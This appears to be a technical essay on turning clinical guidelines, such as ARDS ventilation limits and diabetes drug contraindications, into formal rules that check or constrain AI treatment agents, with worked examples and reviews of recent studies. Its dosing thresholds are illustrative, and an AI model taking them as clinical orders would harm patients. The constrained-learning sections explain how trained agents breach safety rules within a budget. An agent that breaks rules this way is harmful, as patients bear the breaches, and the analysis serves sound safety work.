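The recommendation names two quantities, but a working rule needs seven variables: height, sex, the proposed tidal volume V, the present tidal volume V₀, the plateau pressure, the breathing rate and the pH of arterial blood. Each measurement needs a fixed unit. ARDSNet's *Mechanical Ventilation Protocol Summary* (2008), a card from the American research network on ARDS, gives the weight formula for men as 50 + 2.3 × (height − 60), with height in inches. If a programmer enters a height of 175 cm without converting it, the patient's predicted weight becomes 314.5 kg and his largest permitted breath about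 2.5 litres. A check for implausible weights would catch this mistake, but it would not catch a record that lists a man as a woman.

The word "lower" in "lower tidal volumes" is also vague. ARDSNet starts at 8 mL/kg and reduces the volume by 1 mL/kg at intervals of two hours or less until it reaches 6, whereas the UCSF Hospital Handbook's *Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome (ARDS)* starts at 6. The handbook also allows a plateau pressure of exactly 30, which the 2017 recommendation does not. In this example, the builders set hard limits of 4 and 8 mL/kg, allow a pressure of 30, and use 6 mL/kg as a target in the reward. Without the lower limit, an agent could set breaths of 50 mL and still follow the rule. The builders also apply the rule to every ventilated adult, whether or not a doctor has diagnosed ARDS.

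There is an exception for acidosis because small breaths remove less carbon dioxide, which makes the blood more acid. PulmCCM's *Mechanical Ventilation in ARDS* explains that keeping the plateau pressure low usually requires breaths small enough to cause acidosis, which is sometimes severe. The protocol's goal is a pH of 7.30 to 7.45, according to Unbound Medicine's *ARDS Network Strategies*. If the pH is too low, the agent first raises the breathing rate, up to 35 breaths a minute. Suppose the unit's doctors also let it enlarge the breath despite a high plateau pressure if the pH is below 7.15 with the rate already at 35. It may then add up to 1 mL/kg at a time, but never go beyond 8 mL/kg.

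The builders also have to decide how old a reading may be and what the software should assume when a reading is missing. The time limits below are examples.

| Variable | Unit | Oldest reading accepted | If missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and sex | cm; male or female | This admission | Make no change; ask a nurse to measure or check |
| Present tidal volume | mL | Live | Make no change |
| Plateau pressure | cmH₂O | 4 hours | Assume it is above 30 |
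| pH | none | 1 hour | Assume the exception does not apply |
| Breathing rate | breaths per minute | Live | Assume it is below 35 |

The finished rule is short:

```
W = 50 + 0.91 × (height − 152.4)      (for women, 45.5 instead of 50)

permit V if    4W ≤ V ≤ 8W
         and ( V ≤ V₀
               or plateau ≤ 30
               or (pH < 7.15 and rate ≥ 35 and V ≤ V₀ + W) )

otherwise keep V₀ and call a doctor
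```

If the man has a tidal volume of 423 mL, a plateau pressure of 32, a pH of 7.10 and a respiratory rate of 35, the agent may increase the volume to 490 mL but not to 500, because the limit, V₀ + W, is 494. If his rate is only 28, the agent must raise the rate before it may increase the volume at all.

Every line should state its source and version. The cap of 8 mL/kg comes from the 2017 recommendation, whereas the strong recommendation in the 2026 sepsis guideline only rules out more than 10 mL/kg. The acidosis exception comes from the unit's own doctors. Anyone who later wants to change the cap needs to know which of these sources they are departing from.

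### The same rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with extra symbols for time. Hommersom, Lucas and van Bommel (2008) use it in *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools* to formalise part of a general-practice guideline on type 2 diabetes. Three of their symbols are enough here. G φ means that φ is true now and at every later time. F φ means that φ is true now or at some later time. φ U ψ means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true, and that ψ eventually does.

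With p for plateau pressure and r for breathing rate, the ventilation rule becomes:

G [ set(V) → (4W ≤ V ≤ 8W) ∧ (V ≤ V₀ ∨ p ≤ 30 ∨ (pH < 7.15 ∧ r ≥ 35 ∧ V ≤ V₀ + W)) ]

The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". At every moment from now on, if the agent sets a tidal volume V, then V must lie within the limits and meet at least one of the three conditions in the last bracket.

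A prohibition needs only G, but a duty to act also needs F and, in practice, a deadline. For example, after the agent enlarges a breath under the acidosis exception, somebody should test the blood again. One could write this as G [ x → F≤1h b ], where x means that the agent used the exception and b that a new blood result has arrived. Without the "≤1h", nobody could show a breach, because the test might still come later. The logic that Hommersom and colleagues use has no such deadlines, so a builder would have to add them.

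The "until" operator, U, can express ARDSNet's gradual reduction in tidal volume: G [ start → (V ≤ 8W) U≤4h (V ≤ 6W) ]. Here G means "always", V is tidal volume in mL, and W is predicted body weight in kg. Whenever ventilation starts, tidal volume must stay at or below 8 mL/kg until it reaches 6 mL/kg or less, which must happen within four hours. The deadline is four hours because the reduction takes two steps of at most two hours each. For a man with a predicted body weight of about 70.6 kg, those steps take the volume from 565 to 494 to 423 mL.

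Hommersom and colleagues wanted to prove that a guideline never prescribes a redundant drug or a treatment less effective than an alternative, which is more ambitious than checking single actions. The guideline's text does not contain enough medical knowledge for such a proof, so they added physiology from textbooks. They left out doses and specific time periods because they wanted to reason about the order of treatments. They showed that existing theorem-proving software could do the reasoning without step-by-step human guidance. But a hard constraint on dosing consists mostly of doses and times, so its builder could not leave them out.

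### The older guideline languages

Researchers have designed languages for formalised guidelines since at least the 1990s. In Arden Syntax, one of the first, each module encodes a single decision. According to *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, a module specifies the context in which a rule may be relevant, the conditions that activate it and the action that follows. The ventilation rule would fit in one module, which would run whenever the agent proposed a new tidal volume.

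PROforma, Asbru and GLIF describe whole courses of treatment as networks of decisions and actions, in sequence or in parallel. *Requirements for guidelines systems* explains that PROforma's developers can compile a guideline into a general programming language such as Prolog, while GLIF relies on a separate language, GELLO, for its detailed conditions. Asbru has the finest control over time. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* lists the parts of an Asbru plan, which the ventilation protocol can illustrate. A filter condition must be true at the start (the patient is an adult). A setup condition is one that staff can bring about (someone has measured the patient's height). Other conditions suspend, abort or complete the plan (the tidal volume has reached 6 mL/kg). Asbru also records intentions, such as keeping the plateau pressure at or below 30,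 so that a reviewer can tell whether a departure from the plan still served its purpose.

According to *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?*, a 2003 comparison found that all seven guideline models it examined could represent guidelines as sets of actions carried out over time, so expressive power was apparently not what limited their use. *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* reports very little practical use of such models and attributes this mainly to the gap between the guideline languages and hospital records. In Arden Syntax this gap is called the "curly braces problem". Each module contains local definitions of its data, as *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* describes, so another hospital cannot run it without changes. The number of guidelines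 was another obstacle. In November 2015 one American catalogue listed 486 for hypertension and 517 for heart failure.

Clinical Quality Language, a standard from the health-data organization HL7, is now the usual choice for writing decision support rules and quality measures. It works with several patient data formats, and each rule has both a human-readable and a machine-executable form. Experts still have to translate each guideline into these rules by hand.

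### Language models as translators

Several groups now use language models to translate guidelines into code. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) turns guidance from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence into answer-set programs, in which a line such as `:- set(V), V > cap` forbids both conditions from being true at once. According to the paper, no automatic method has yet been widely adopted. *MedGuideX* (2026) extracts each recommendation's population, condition, action, exceptions and evidence grade, builds a decision tree and compiles it into a Python function. Software then checks that the function runs and agrees with the tree, but this check doesn't detect cases where the tree misrepresents the guideline.

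The best figures on accuracy come from Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*. They had the model DeepSeek-V3.1 translate twelve Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that doctors also use for heart and kidney disease. An author trained in both medicine and data science then checked 565 of the rules and accepted a rule only if every condition and action matched the text. About 80% passed. The model lost the context in 63 of the failures. It might, for example, take a recommendation from a section headed "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) and leave out the condition that the patient has diabetes. It distorted a condition in 14, for instance by reversing a "greater than", and got the strength or direction wrong in nine, for instance by writing "recommend" where the guideline had "should be considered".

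An error rate of one in five is tolerable in a first draft that a clinician will correct line by line, but far too high for rules that go straight into a filter. The most common error produces a rule that is too broad, which looks sensible when read on its own. *From correct arithmetic to clinical safety*, a perspective on paediatric calculators, recommends a check of the code and a separate clinical review of whether it follows the guideline. Formalised guidelines also need both, because a rule can be coded correctly and still misstate the guideline.

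### Finding rules that leave no permitted action

Once rules are written in logic, a solver can search them for contradictions. A solver is a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Most of this work uses Z3. For the ventilation rule, a builder would use it to search for a patient for whom the rule permits no tidal volume.

Two of the rule's clauses can conflict. Suppose the man is receiving breaths of 250 mL, with a plateau pressure of 32 and a pH of 7.35. The lower limit requires V ≥ 282 mL. Because the pressure is above 30 and the acidosis exception does not apply, the other clause requires V ≤ 250 mL. No value of V satisfies both. Such a patient could exist, because doctors may deliberately choose very small breaths when a machine outside the body is removing carbon dioxide from the blood. The rule's last line already refers such patients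 to a doctor, but the builders now know that this will happen every time and can decide whether to exempt them.

Xie and Du ran this kind of search on their twelve guidelines after correcting the translation errors by hand. For each pair of rules, Z3 checked whether one patient could meet both sets of conditions, and the software then compared the actions. They found 37 pairs that gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients, such as continuing and stopping the drug in people on dialysis. In another 115 pairs, the patients covered by one rule were a subset of those covered by the other. The largest group, 2,442 pairs, conflicted only for patients who had two conditions at once. For example, one rule recommends the drug for patients with diabetes and kidney disease, and another contraindicates it for patients with symptomatic low blood pressure.

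That is 94% of all the conflicts by these counts (the abstract gives 90.6%), but the figure makes the guidelines look worse than they are. A contraindication is supposed to override a recommendation, and few doctors would find the low-blood-pressure example puzzling. A single contraindication also conflicts with every recommendation that covers patients who might have it, so the number of pairs grows quickly. Some conflicts are only differences of emphasis. In one printed example, one rule contraindicates metformin when kidney function is below 30 and the other advises against it below 45, so an agent that withholds the drug below 45 obeys both. The 37 direct contradictions are the serious finding, while for the rest the builder mostly has to state which rule takes priority.

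Checking rules in pairs can also miss a conflict among three. Suppose a hospital adds a rule that in severe acidosis the ventilator must deliver at least 20 litres a minute, while the cap on breath size and the ceiling of 35 breaths a minute still apply. Any two of these rules are compatible, but for the man of 175 cm the agent can deliver at most 35 breaths of 0.565 litres, or 19.8 litres a minute. No setting satisfies all three rules for men shorter than about 176 cm or women shorter than about 181 cm, which is nearly all women. A builder should therefore give the solver all the rules at once.

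In Xie and Du's test on 226 pairs of rules, GPT-5 found 19% of the conflicts by reading the rules, while the solver pipeline found 90%. This comparison somewhat overstates the pipeline's advantage over language models, because the pairs came from the pipeline's own output, with experts correcting the labels, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.

### VerClin

Formal rules can also guide what a language model writes. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, which uses logic to match guidelines to a patient's case and then gives those guidelines to a language model to write the answer.

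A model first turns each guideline into triggers (strong, moderate or weak), exclusions and a priority from critical to low. Another step turns the conversation into separate claims, each with its subject, its time and the exact words that support it. A deterministic program then gives every condition one of four values: entailed, contradicted, both or unknown. If the ventilator's log has a plateau pressure of 28 and the nurse's chart has 33 for the same moment, the condition "pressure above 30" is both entailed and contradicted. If nobody measured the pressure, the condition is unknown. The program queries a language model about an unknown condition only if the answer could change the result. Several specialist agents, also language models, then discard matched guidelines that do not suit the case.

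VerClin orders the remaining guidelines by 1 + priority rank + trigger rank, with the lowest totals first. Priority runs from 0 (critical) to 3 (low), and trigger strength runs from 0 (strong) to 2 (weak). A critical guideline with a weak trigger scores 3, so it comes before a low-priority guideline with a strong trigger, which scores 4. This keeps an unlikely but deadly diagnosis, such as a clot in the lung, under consideration. But the critical guideline with a weak trigger ties with a medium-priority guideline that has a strong trigger.

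Fan and colleagues compared VerClin with GPT-5.2, the model that writes VerClin's final answers. They ran GPT-5.2 both alone and with the five most relevant guideline texts in its prompt. The three tests were HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional, which contain health conversations that graders mark against checklists, and a 211-case subset of LLMEval-Med.

| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med subset |
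|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 40.35 | 46.92 | 85.31 |
| GPT-5.2 with five guideline texts | 45.71 | 69.89 | 90.52 |
| VerClin | 50.44 | 74.38 | 90.52 |

Most of the gain on HealthBench Professional came from having the guidelines at all. VerClin's further lead of 4.5 points over a system that merely pasted in the text is hard to attribute to logic. VerClin's developers acknowledge that they had corrected its rules using failures on the same benchmarks, and without those corrections its score fell to 69.45, just below that of the other system. Two other parts of VerClin seemed to help. The score fell by 8.7 points without the model's judgments on unknown conditions, and by 5.7 without the separate channel that passes on the guidelines' exact sentences.

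The matched guidelines in VerClin act as soft constraints, though it calls them simply "constraints". The model is instructed to include them in its final answer, but no program checks whether it did. VerClin also applies a guideline when an exclusion is unknown, which would be unsafe in a filter. For example, advice to give a drug unless the patient is pregnant would still apply if nobody had recorded whether she was. That may be acceptable in material for a model to consider, but an agent that writes prescriptions should assume that an unknown exclusion applies.

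### A rule base that clinicians wrote for mental-health chatbots

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, did build a filter on the output. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised four checks on a chatbot's replies:

- In a crisis, or in any conversation about self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers.
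- If distress or impairment is moderate or worse, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine it names.
- In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or approve of the behaviour.

The checks depend on sixteen facts, seven about the user's message and nine about the reply. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, answers questions about fifteen of them, and software determines the sixteenth (whether the reply contains 988 or 911) by matching text. The rules always give the same verdict for the same facts. There are only 393,216 valid combinations of facts, so software could test every one and confirm, for example, that each leads to exactly one outcome. The Z3 solver separately proved seven properties, including that disordered eating short of a crisis never triggers the first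 check.

Writing the rules forced the clinicians to decide what they meant. In a pilot, they agreed only moderately on when crisis resources were relevant (a kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), partly because it was unclear whether "self-harm" included self-injury without suicidal intent. One of them decided in writing that it does. Some of the definitions are still crude. A reply that names a crisis line without giving its number fails the first check, and "1,200 calories is too low" counts as giving a numeric target.

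The researchers also gave the rules as text to the same Llama model and asked it to judge replies directly. The judge and the rule base reached the same outcome in only 35% of 294 conversations. The judge also made a mistake that the rule base cannot make. Of 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911, it marked 55 as needing a crisis resource, although the same model, when asked only whether the reply contained one, answered yes for 54 of those 55.

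The system made other errors more often than the judge did. Measured against the clinicians' labels, it raised a false crisis alarm on 39 of 81 messages, while the judge did so on 23. Each missed 2 of 13 real violations. In a sample of 50 plainly harmless conversations, the system blocked 22 replies and the judge blocked 4. Lyu and colleagues do not consider the system ready for users.

### Errors in the rule and errors in the facts

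A formal rule can fail because the rule itself is wrong or because its input facts are wrong, and the two faults need different repairs. Keeping rules and facts separate lets a builder change one without changing the other.

Lyu and colleagues tested the rules and the facts separately after a revision made their filter much stricter. On 500 held-out borderline prompts, the number of blocked replies had risen from 30 (6%) to 80 (16%). Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one outcome, while applying the old rules to the new facts blocked 74 replies. The revision had also reworded the questions to the language model, and the model now often left "acute distress" undetermined. The filter blocked more replies because it treats an undetermined fact as the more dangerous possibility.

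Under that policy, the filter blocked 80 of the 500 replies and added a line recommending a professional to another 364, in 359 cases because the model had not determined a grade of distress or impairment. If the filter had ignored undetermined facts, it would have blocked only 24 replies. If it had sent them to a person, it would have referred 431 conversations. The clinicians saw the drawbacks and kept the cautious policy. Referral may well be the better choice in a ventilator or prescribing system, where a doctor is on call, but a filter that refers 86% of cases leaves most of the work to people.

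Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, measured both kinds of error in lung-cancer treatment. In their system, MedDEx, a language model reads the record, and fixed rules calculate the cancer's stage and select one of nine treatment scenarios. They tested the same scenario rules with better and worse input. The selected scenario matched the clinicians' own plan 67.0% of the time when the input was structured facts and a calculated stage, but only 24.7% of the time when it was a free-text summary and a stage estimated by the model.

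They also kept the facts the same and replaced the rules with the models' own reasoning. Given the correct stage, the rules matched the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases. The models' best result was 59.5%, when they were given the guideline's criteria, and asking them to reason step by step did not help. The models were small, at seven to eight billion parameters, so larger ones might narrow the gap. The clinicians' plans are also an imperfect standard, since in some of the 20% of cases where the rules did not match them, the doctor may have departed from the guideline for good reason.

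A wrong fact does harm only when it changes the decision. At its best, MedDEx got the exact stage right in only 27% of the English cases in the degraded-facts test, but it usually chose the matching scenario because neighbouring stages often share a treatment. An error of 1 cm in the man's height moves his cap by about 7 mL, which hardly matters, but an error in a pH close to 7.15 can switch the acidosis exception on or off. Builders should spend most of their effort checking facts near a threshold.

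Errors in the rule are harder to see, because every fact is correct and the software does exactly what its programmers wrote. The ventilation rule, for example, checks the plateau pressure before the change, but the limit is meant to control the pressure afterwards. Suppose the man is on 423 mL with a plateau pressure of 29 cmH₂O and a PEEP of 10. The rule permits 560 mL. If his lungs stay equally stiff, the 19 cmH₂O above PEEP grows in proportion to the breath, to about 25, and the plateau pressure reaches 35. A solver would not detect this flaw, because the rule contradicts nothing. Someone who knows ventilators has to find it by working through an example patient, or the software has to predict the pressure before it lets the agent act.

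## Training a treatment policy under limits

Software that checks an agent's actions against a formalised guideline can also count breaches during training. The training program can then treat those breaches as the cost in a constrained MDP. Someone has to specify the cost explicitly for this approach, although researchers also try to infer costs from clinicians' records.

### The constrained MDP and its multiplier

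For a policy π, let J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] be the expected total reward and J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] the expected total cost, both discounted. The problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. Most learning methods can only maximise a single number, so the usual approach, Lagrangian relaxation, combines the two totals:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose we choose, for each policy, the λ that minimizes L. If the policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ lowers L without limit. If the policy stays within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_r(π). The policy with the highest minimized L is therefore the best policy within the budget, which is the solution to the original problem.

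In practice the program works in the opposite order, first finding the best policy for a fixed λ and then looking for the λ that makes this best value of L smallest. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem in this form. When λ is fixed, λd is a constant, and the rest of L is E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ − λcₜ)], the return of an ordinary MDP whose reward is r − λc. Swapping a maximum and a minimum can change the answer, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that it does not in constrained MDPs. The same paper guarantees convergence to the best policy only in the limit of infinite data, so the guarantee does not apply to a hospital's finite data.

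### An optimal agent that breaks the rule

Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments for each patient. Treatment A has a reward of 10 but breaches a rule, so it has a cost of 1. Treatment B has a reward of 6 and no cost. The budget d is 0.1.

If the agent uses A with probability p, its expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and its expected cost is p. The reward grows with p, so the best policy uses the whole budget by setting p = 0.1, which gives an expected reward of 6.4.

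The multiplier comes from L = 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.1), in which p has the coefficient 4 − λ. The agent does best by always using A if λ is below 4 and never using it if λ is above 4. At λ = 4 the two treatments are equally good, and L is 6.4 whatever p is. The multiplier is therefore the reward gained per unit increase in the budget. Raising the budget by 0.01, from 0.10 to 0.11, would raise the reward by four times as much, from 6.40 to 6.44.

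If A is a breath above the cap of 8 mL/kg, about 100 of every 1,000 patients will receive one. The training hasn't failed, because a policy that never exceeded the cap would score only 6, which is worse by the builders' own definition.

### The update loop

Nobody knows the right multiplier beforehand, so the program adjusts it during training:

1. Choose a starting λ, such as zero, and a starting policy.
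2. Run the policy on a batch of simulated patients and record the rewards and costs.
3. Change the policy slightly so that the average of r − λc goes up.
4. Work out the batch's average cost, c̄, and replace λ with λ + η(c̄ − d), or with zero if the result is negative. Here η is a small step size.
5. Go back to step 2 until the policy and λ settle down.

λ tends to rise while the policy breaches the limit and fall otherwise (*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

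In the example, suppose for simplicity that η = 0.05, λ starts at 0, and the policy switches fully to the better treatment in each batch. The agent uses only A at first, so c̄ is 1 and λ rises by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 per batch. After 89 batches, λ passes 4. The agent then switches to B, and λ falls by 0.005 per batch until A looks better again. Nine falls undo one rise, so from then on the agent uses A in about one batch in ten.

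The average use of A across training is right, but each policy uses A either always or never, so a builder who keeps only the last one could release an agent that always breaks the rule. One remedy is a mixture policy, which *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) defines as drawing one of several policies at random at the start and following it throughout. One in ten patients would then be treated under the rule-breaking policy for their whole stay.

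The first 89 batches would also be intolerable if the patients were real. Ni and Kamgarpour require safe exploration, meaning that every policy tried in the real world must satisfy the limit. Their program first trains in simulation, where breaches are harmless, to find one cautious policy that meets the limit in all the simulated tasks. In the real task, it starts from that policy and gradually mixes in better ones. They tested the method only in a gridworld, a simple artificial maze, and not on anything like a patient.

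### Fixed penalties and constrained policy optimisation

A fixed penalty is a multiplier that never changes. In the example, the agent always uses A under a penalty of 3 and never uses it under a penalty of 5. If the reward for A later rises from 10 to 12, the gain from a breach becomes 6, and the penalty of 5 stops deterring the agent without warning. The update loop would raise λ to 6 automatically. In the follow-up study of the AI Clinician, the penalty stayed at 30 points although it removed few of the hazardous decisions. A multiplier would have kept rising for as long as those decisions exceeded the budget.

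Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose behavioural-health software that combines a fixed reward penalty for safety violations with a multiplier that controls a separate cost for ethical or emotional harm. They describe the constraints as hard safety limits, but their limit, d, is a tolerance for harms such as user distress. It caps only the expected total, so individual breaches are allowed. The proposal is conceptual, and they leave experiments to later work.

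Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the limit at each update. The program estimates how small changes in the policy would alter the reward and the cost. It then makes the change that gains the most estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost within d and the new policy close to the old one, where the estimates are reasonably accurate. If the current policy is over the limit, the program first reduces the cost. An agent that starts by always using B would raise p from 0 to 0.1 and stop there, without the 89 batches of breaches.

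The estimates are approximate, so the policy can still go slightly over the limit, and Keerthana and Gupta therefore credit the method with "near-constraint satisfaction". The method also solves the same problem as the multiplier, so the finished agent still uses A one time in ten.

### Who receives the permitted breaches

A budget of 0.02 breaches per patient allows 20 breaches among 1,000 patients, and the optimisation places them where each one appears to gain the most reward.

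Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients have cirrhosis, and a breach appears to gain five points for each of them and one point for anybody else. The best policy uses all 20 breaches on patients with cirrhosis, so 40 per cent of that group receive treatment that breaks the rule and none of the other 950 patients do.

The apparent gain may also be an error. Estimates are least reliable for patients with few records, and a program that looks for the largest gains will tend to select the largest overestimates. Breaches can therefore be concentrated in a small group because there is so little data on it.

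Builders can set a separate budget for each group, with its own cost and multiplier. A budget of 0.02 breaches per patient would then allow an average of one breach among the 50 patients with cirrhosis. But a batch of 100 simulated patients would include only about five with cirrhosis, so the program would have to adjust that group's multiplier using very little data. The builders also have to identify the group in advance.

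### A budget of zero

If costs are never negative, setting d = 0 turns a limit on the average cost into a limit on every decision. Such costs can average zero only if each one is zero, so the policy may not breach the rule at any step it could reach. This does not hold if costs can be negative. Ni and Kamgarpour allow constraint values between −1 and 1, and on such a scale a very safe decision could offset a dangerous one.

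Learning is harder when the cost limit d is zero. Many proofs about constrained MDPs assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have an expected cost strictly below the limit. When costs are non-negative, no policy can have an expected cost below zero, so the condition always fails at d = 0. Some methods, such as *SHAPO* (2026), exclude this case by assuming a limit above zero.

Without Slater's condition, there may be no finite multiplier that works. Suppose that exceeding the cap on breath size by x mL/kg raises the estimated reward by 4x, and the builders record a cost of x². For a given λ, the agent maximises 4x − λx², so it chooses x = 2/λ. The excess is 0.5 mL/kg at λ = 4 and 0.005 mL/kg at λ = 400, and it doesn't reach zero at any finite λ. Recording a cost of 1 for any excess, however small, solves this particular problem, because a large enough λ then outweighs the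 reward from every excess.

With d = 0, step 4 also adds ηc̄ to the multiplier λ, and c̄ is never negative, so λ can never fall. If faulty sensor readings produce false breaches, their effect on λ is permanent. If some breaches are unavoidable, λ grows without bound and the reward eventually hardly matters. For example, a patient who arrives with a lactate of 6 mmol/L is in breach of a limit of 4 before the agent has done anything. A budget of zero therefore suits costs that depend on the agent's actions, such as an excessive dose, better than costs that depend on the patient's condition.

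Rare breaches are also hard to correct in training. If a policy breaks the rule once in 10,000 decisions, about 81% of batches of 2,048 decisions will contain no breach (0.9999²⁰⁴⁸), and those batches will provide no signal for correcting the policy.

### Limits on each step and on the worst outcomes

A limit on each step can be built into the training problem from the start. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every time t, where x is the state and h is a function that is positive only in unsafe states. For lactate, h could be the current level minus 4. An hour at 3 then cannot offset an hour at 5, as it could if the limit applied to the average. The method needs a different multiplier for each state because the limit may be easy to meet in one state and nearly impossible in another.

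The paper assumes that the current state and action determine the next state exactly. Patients are less predictable, so a trained policy can at best make an unsafe state unlikely. A mask or a shield can enforce a rule about actions more reliably, because it blocks the forbidden action whatever the policy has learned.

Another option is to limit the conditional value at risk, which at 1% is the average cost (here, the number of breaches) among the worst-off 1% of patients. Suppose one policy causes a single breach in each of 20 patients out of 1,000, and another causes ten breaches in each of two patients. Both average 0.02 breaches per patient. But among the worst-off ten patients, the first policy averages one breach and the second averages two, so a limit of 1 permits only the first.

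The size of the tail matters, because over the worst-off 5% both policies average the same 0.4. A tail limit also requires many simulated patients, since the worst 1% of a batch of 100 is one person. It is still a soft constraint, because the first policy passes despite its 20 breaches.

### Diabetes and sepsis: rules added after training

The earlier paper *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) formulated diabetes treatment as a problem with strict limits but applied them only after training. It used data from 1,302,461 clinic visits by 71,863 patients with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit the agent chose one of 13 options: keep, raise or lower the present doses, or start a drug from one of ten groups. The agent gained one point if the patient's long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) was at or below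 7% at the next visit, and lost two for severe low blood sugar and four for complications or death.

One agent used an ordinary method, a double deep Q-network. A second used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records. A third used conservative Q-learning on rebalanced data, in which rare treatments appeared more often. The table gives the percentage of relevant visits at which each agent followed four guideline rules before the rules were enforced. In the table, eGFR is a measure of kidney function.

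| Rule | Clinicians | Conservative | Conservative, rebalanced | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not start metformin if eGFR is below 30 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 90.0 |
| Do not start an SGLT2 inhibitor if eGFR is below 45 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 88.1 |
| Do not start a GLP-1 drug in a patient with pancreatitis | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 94.3 |
| Do not start a sulphonylurea over the age of 70 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 93.1 | 93.1 |

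The conservative agent mostly obeyed the rules because it imitated clinicians who did. It made the same choice as the clinicians at 62.5% of visits, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary agent. Rebalancing the data raised the policy's estimated value from 3.7 to 5.7, but the policy then agreed with clinicians at 41.3% of visits and broke the age rule more often. Imitation is a poor basis for safety in an agent meant to improve on current practice, because the agent becomes less likely to follow the rules as it departs from what clinicians do.

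Nambiar and colleagues then made each agent choose the permitted action with the highest estimated value, so that it could no longer break any of the four rules. The estimated value of the plain conservative agent's policy hardly changed (3.65 before and 3.70 after). These policy estimates come from importance sampling and are hard to trust. The clinicians' estimated value was −6.7, with a standard deviation of 3.5 across three runs, even though the conservative agent chose the same treatment as the clinicians at most visits.

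The rules may also be worth including in training, because an agent that learned without them values each action as if it could do anything later. It may choose a permitted drug today as preparation for a forbidden one next month, and when the filter blocks the second drug, the first may turn out to have been a mistake. This probably mattered little in the diabetes study, where there were so few breaches, but it could matter for an agent whose plans often include forbidden actions.

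The sepsis half of the study used 18,923 intensive-care stays and the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses as the AI Clinician, but it did not test any guideline rules. The conservative agent's choices matched the clinicians' 30.1% of the time. Its estimated value was 0.175, compared with 0.095 for the clinicians, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival.

### MedGym: a limit that held only for familiar patients

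Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) put the limit into training in *MedGym*. They built 770 simulated sepsis patients, each from one real patient's intensive-care record. Each simulation combines simple equations for the body's responses with a neural network that corrects the equations. An agent treats a simulated patient for 96 hours and makes 20 decisions about oxygen, vasopressor and fluid. Its reward falls as the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, rises, with an extra penalty for vasopressor use.

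At each decision, the program counted how many of three criteria were breached: a vasopressor dose at or above a ceiling, lactate of 4 mmol/L or more, and blood oxygen saturation of 88% or less. It used the update loop with a limit of 0.1 on the average count per decision. Over 20 decisions in four days, that allows an average of two breaches per patient.

Wang and colleagues tested the policies on 70 patients. Each policy had trained on the test patient's own simulator, a model of a cluster of similar patients, or a model of the whole population. The table gives the average percentage of time with lactate below 4 for two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO, with decisions at fixed intervals.

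| Trained on | TRPO, no limit | TRPO, limit | PPO, no limit | PPO, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own simulator | 93.2 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 97.7 |
| A cluster of similar patients | 92.2 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
| The whole population | 91.2 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 90.8 |

The limit helped only when the agent had trained on the same simulator it was tested on. For those policies, it barely affected treatment results. The average SOFA score under TRPO was 6.46 without the limit and 6.41 with it. But a hospital has no such simulator for a patient who has just arrived. For cluster and population policies, Wang and colleagues found no consistent safety advantage, probably because a limit that holds on average in one model need not hold for a patient who responds differently. Each policy came from a single training run and results varied widely between patients, so the small differences in the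 lower rows mean little.

The risk was also spread unevenly across patients, which the averages don't show. Under the population policy trained with TRPO and the limit, patients spent an average of 10.4 of the 96 hours with lactate at or above 4, with a standard deviation of 28.3 hours. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 29.9 hours, which would occur if some patients were above the threshold for all 96 hours and the rest never were. The real pattern must have been close to this, with roughly seven or eight of the 70 patients above the threshold for most of the four days. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute most of the variation in excess lactate to a few patients who started with high levels.

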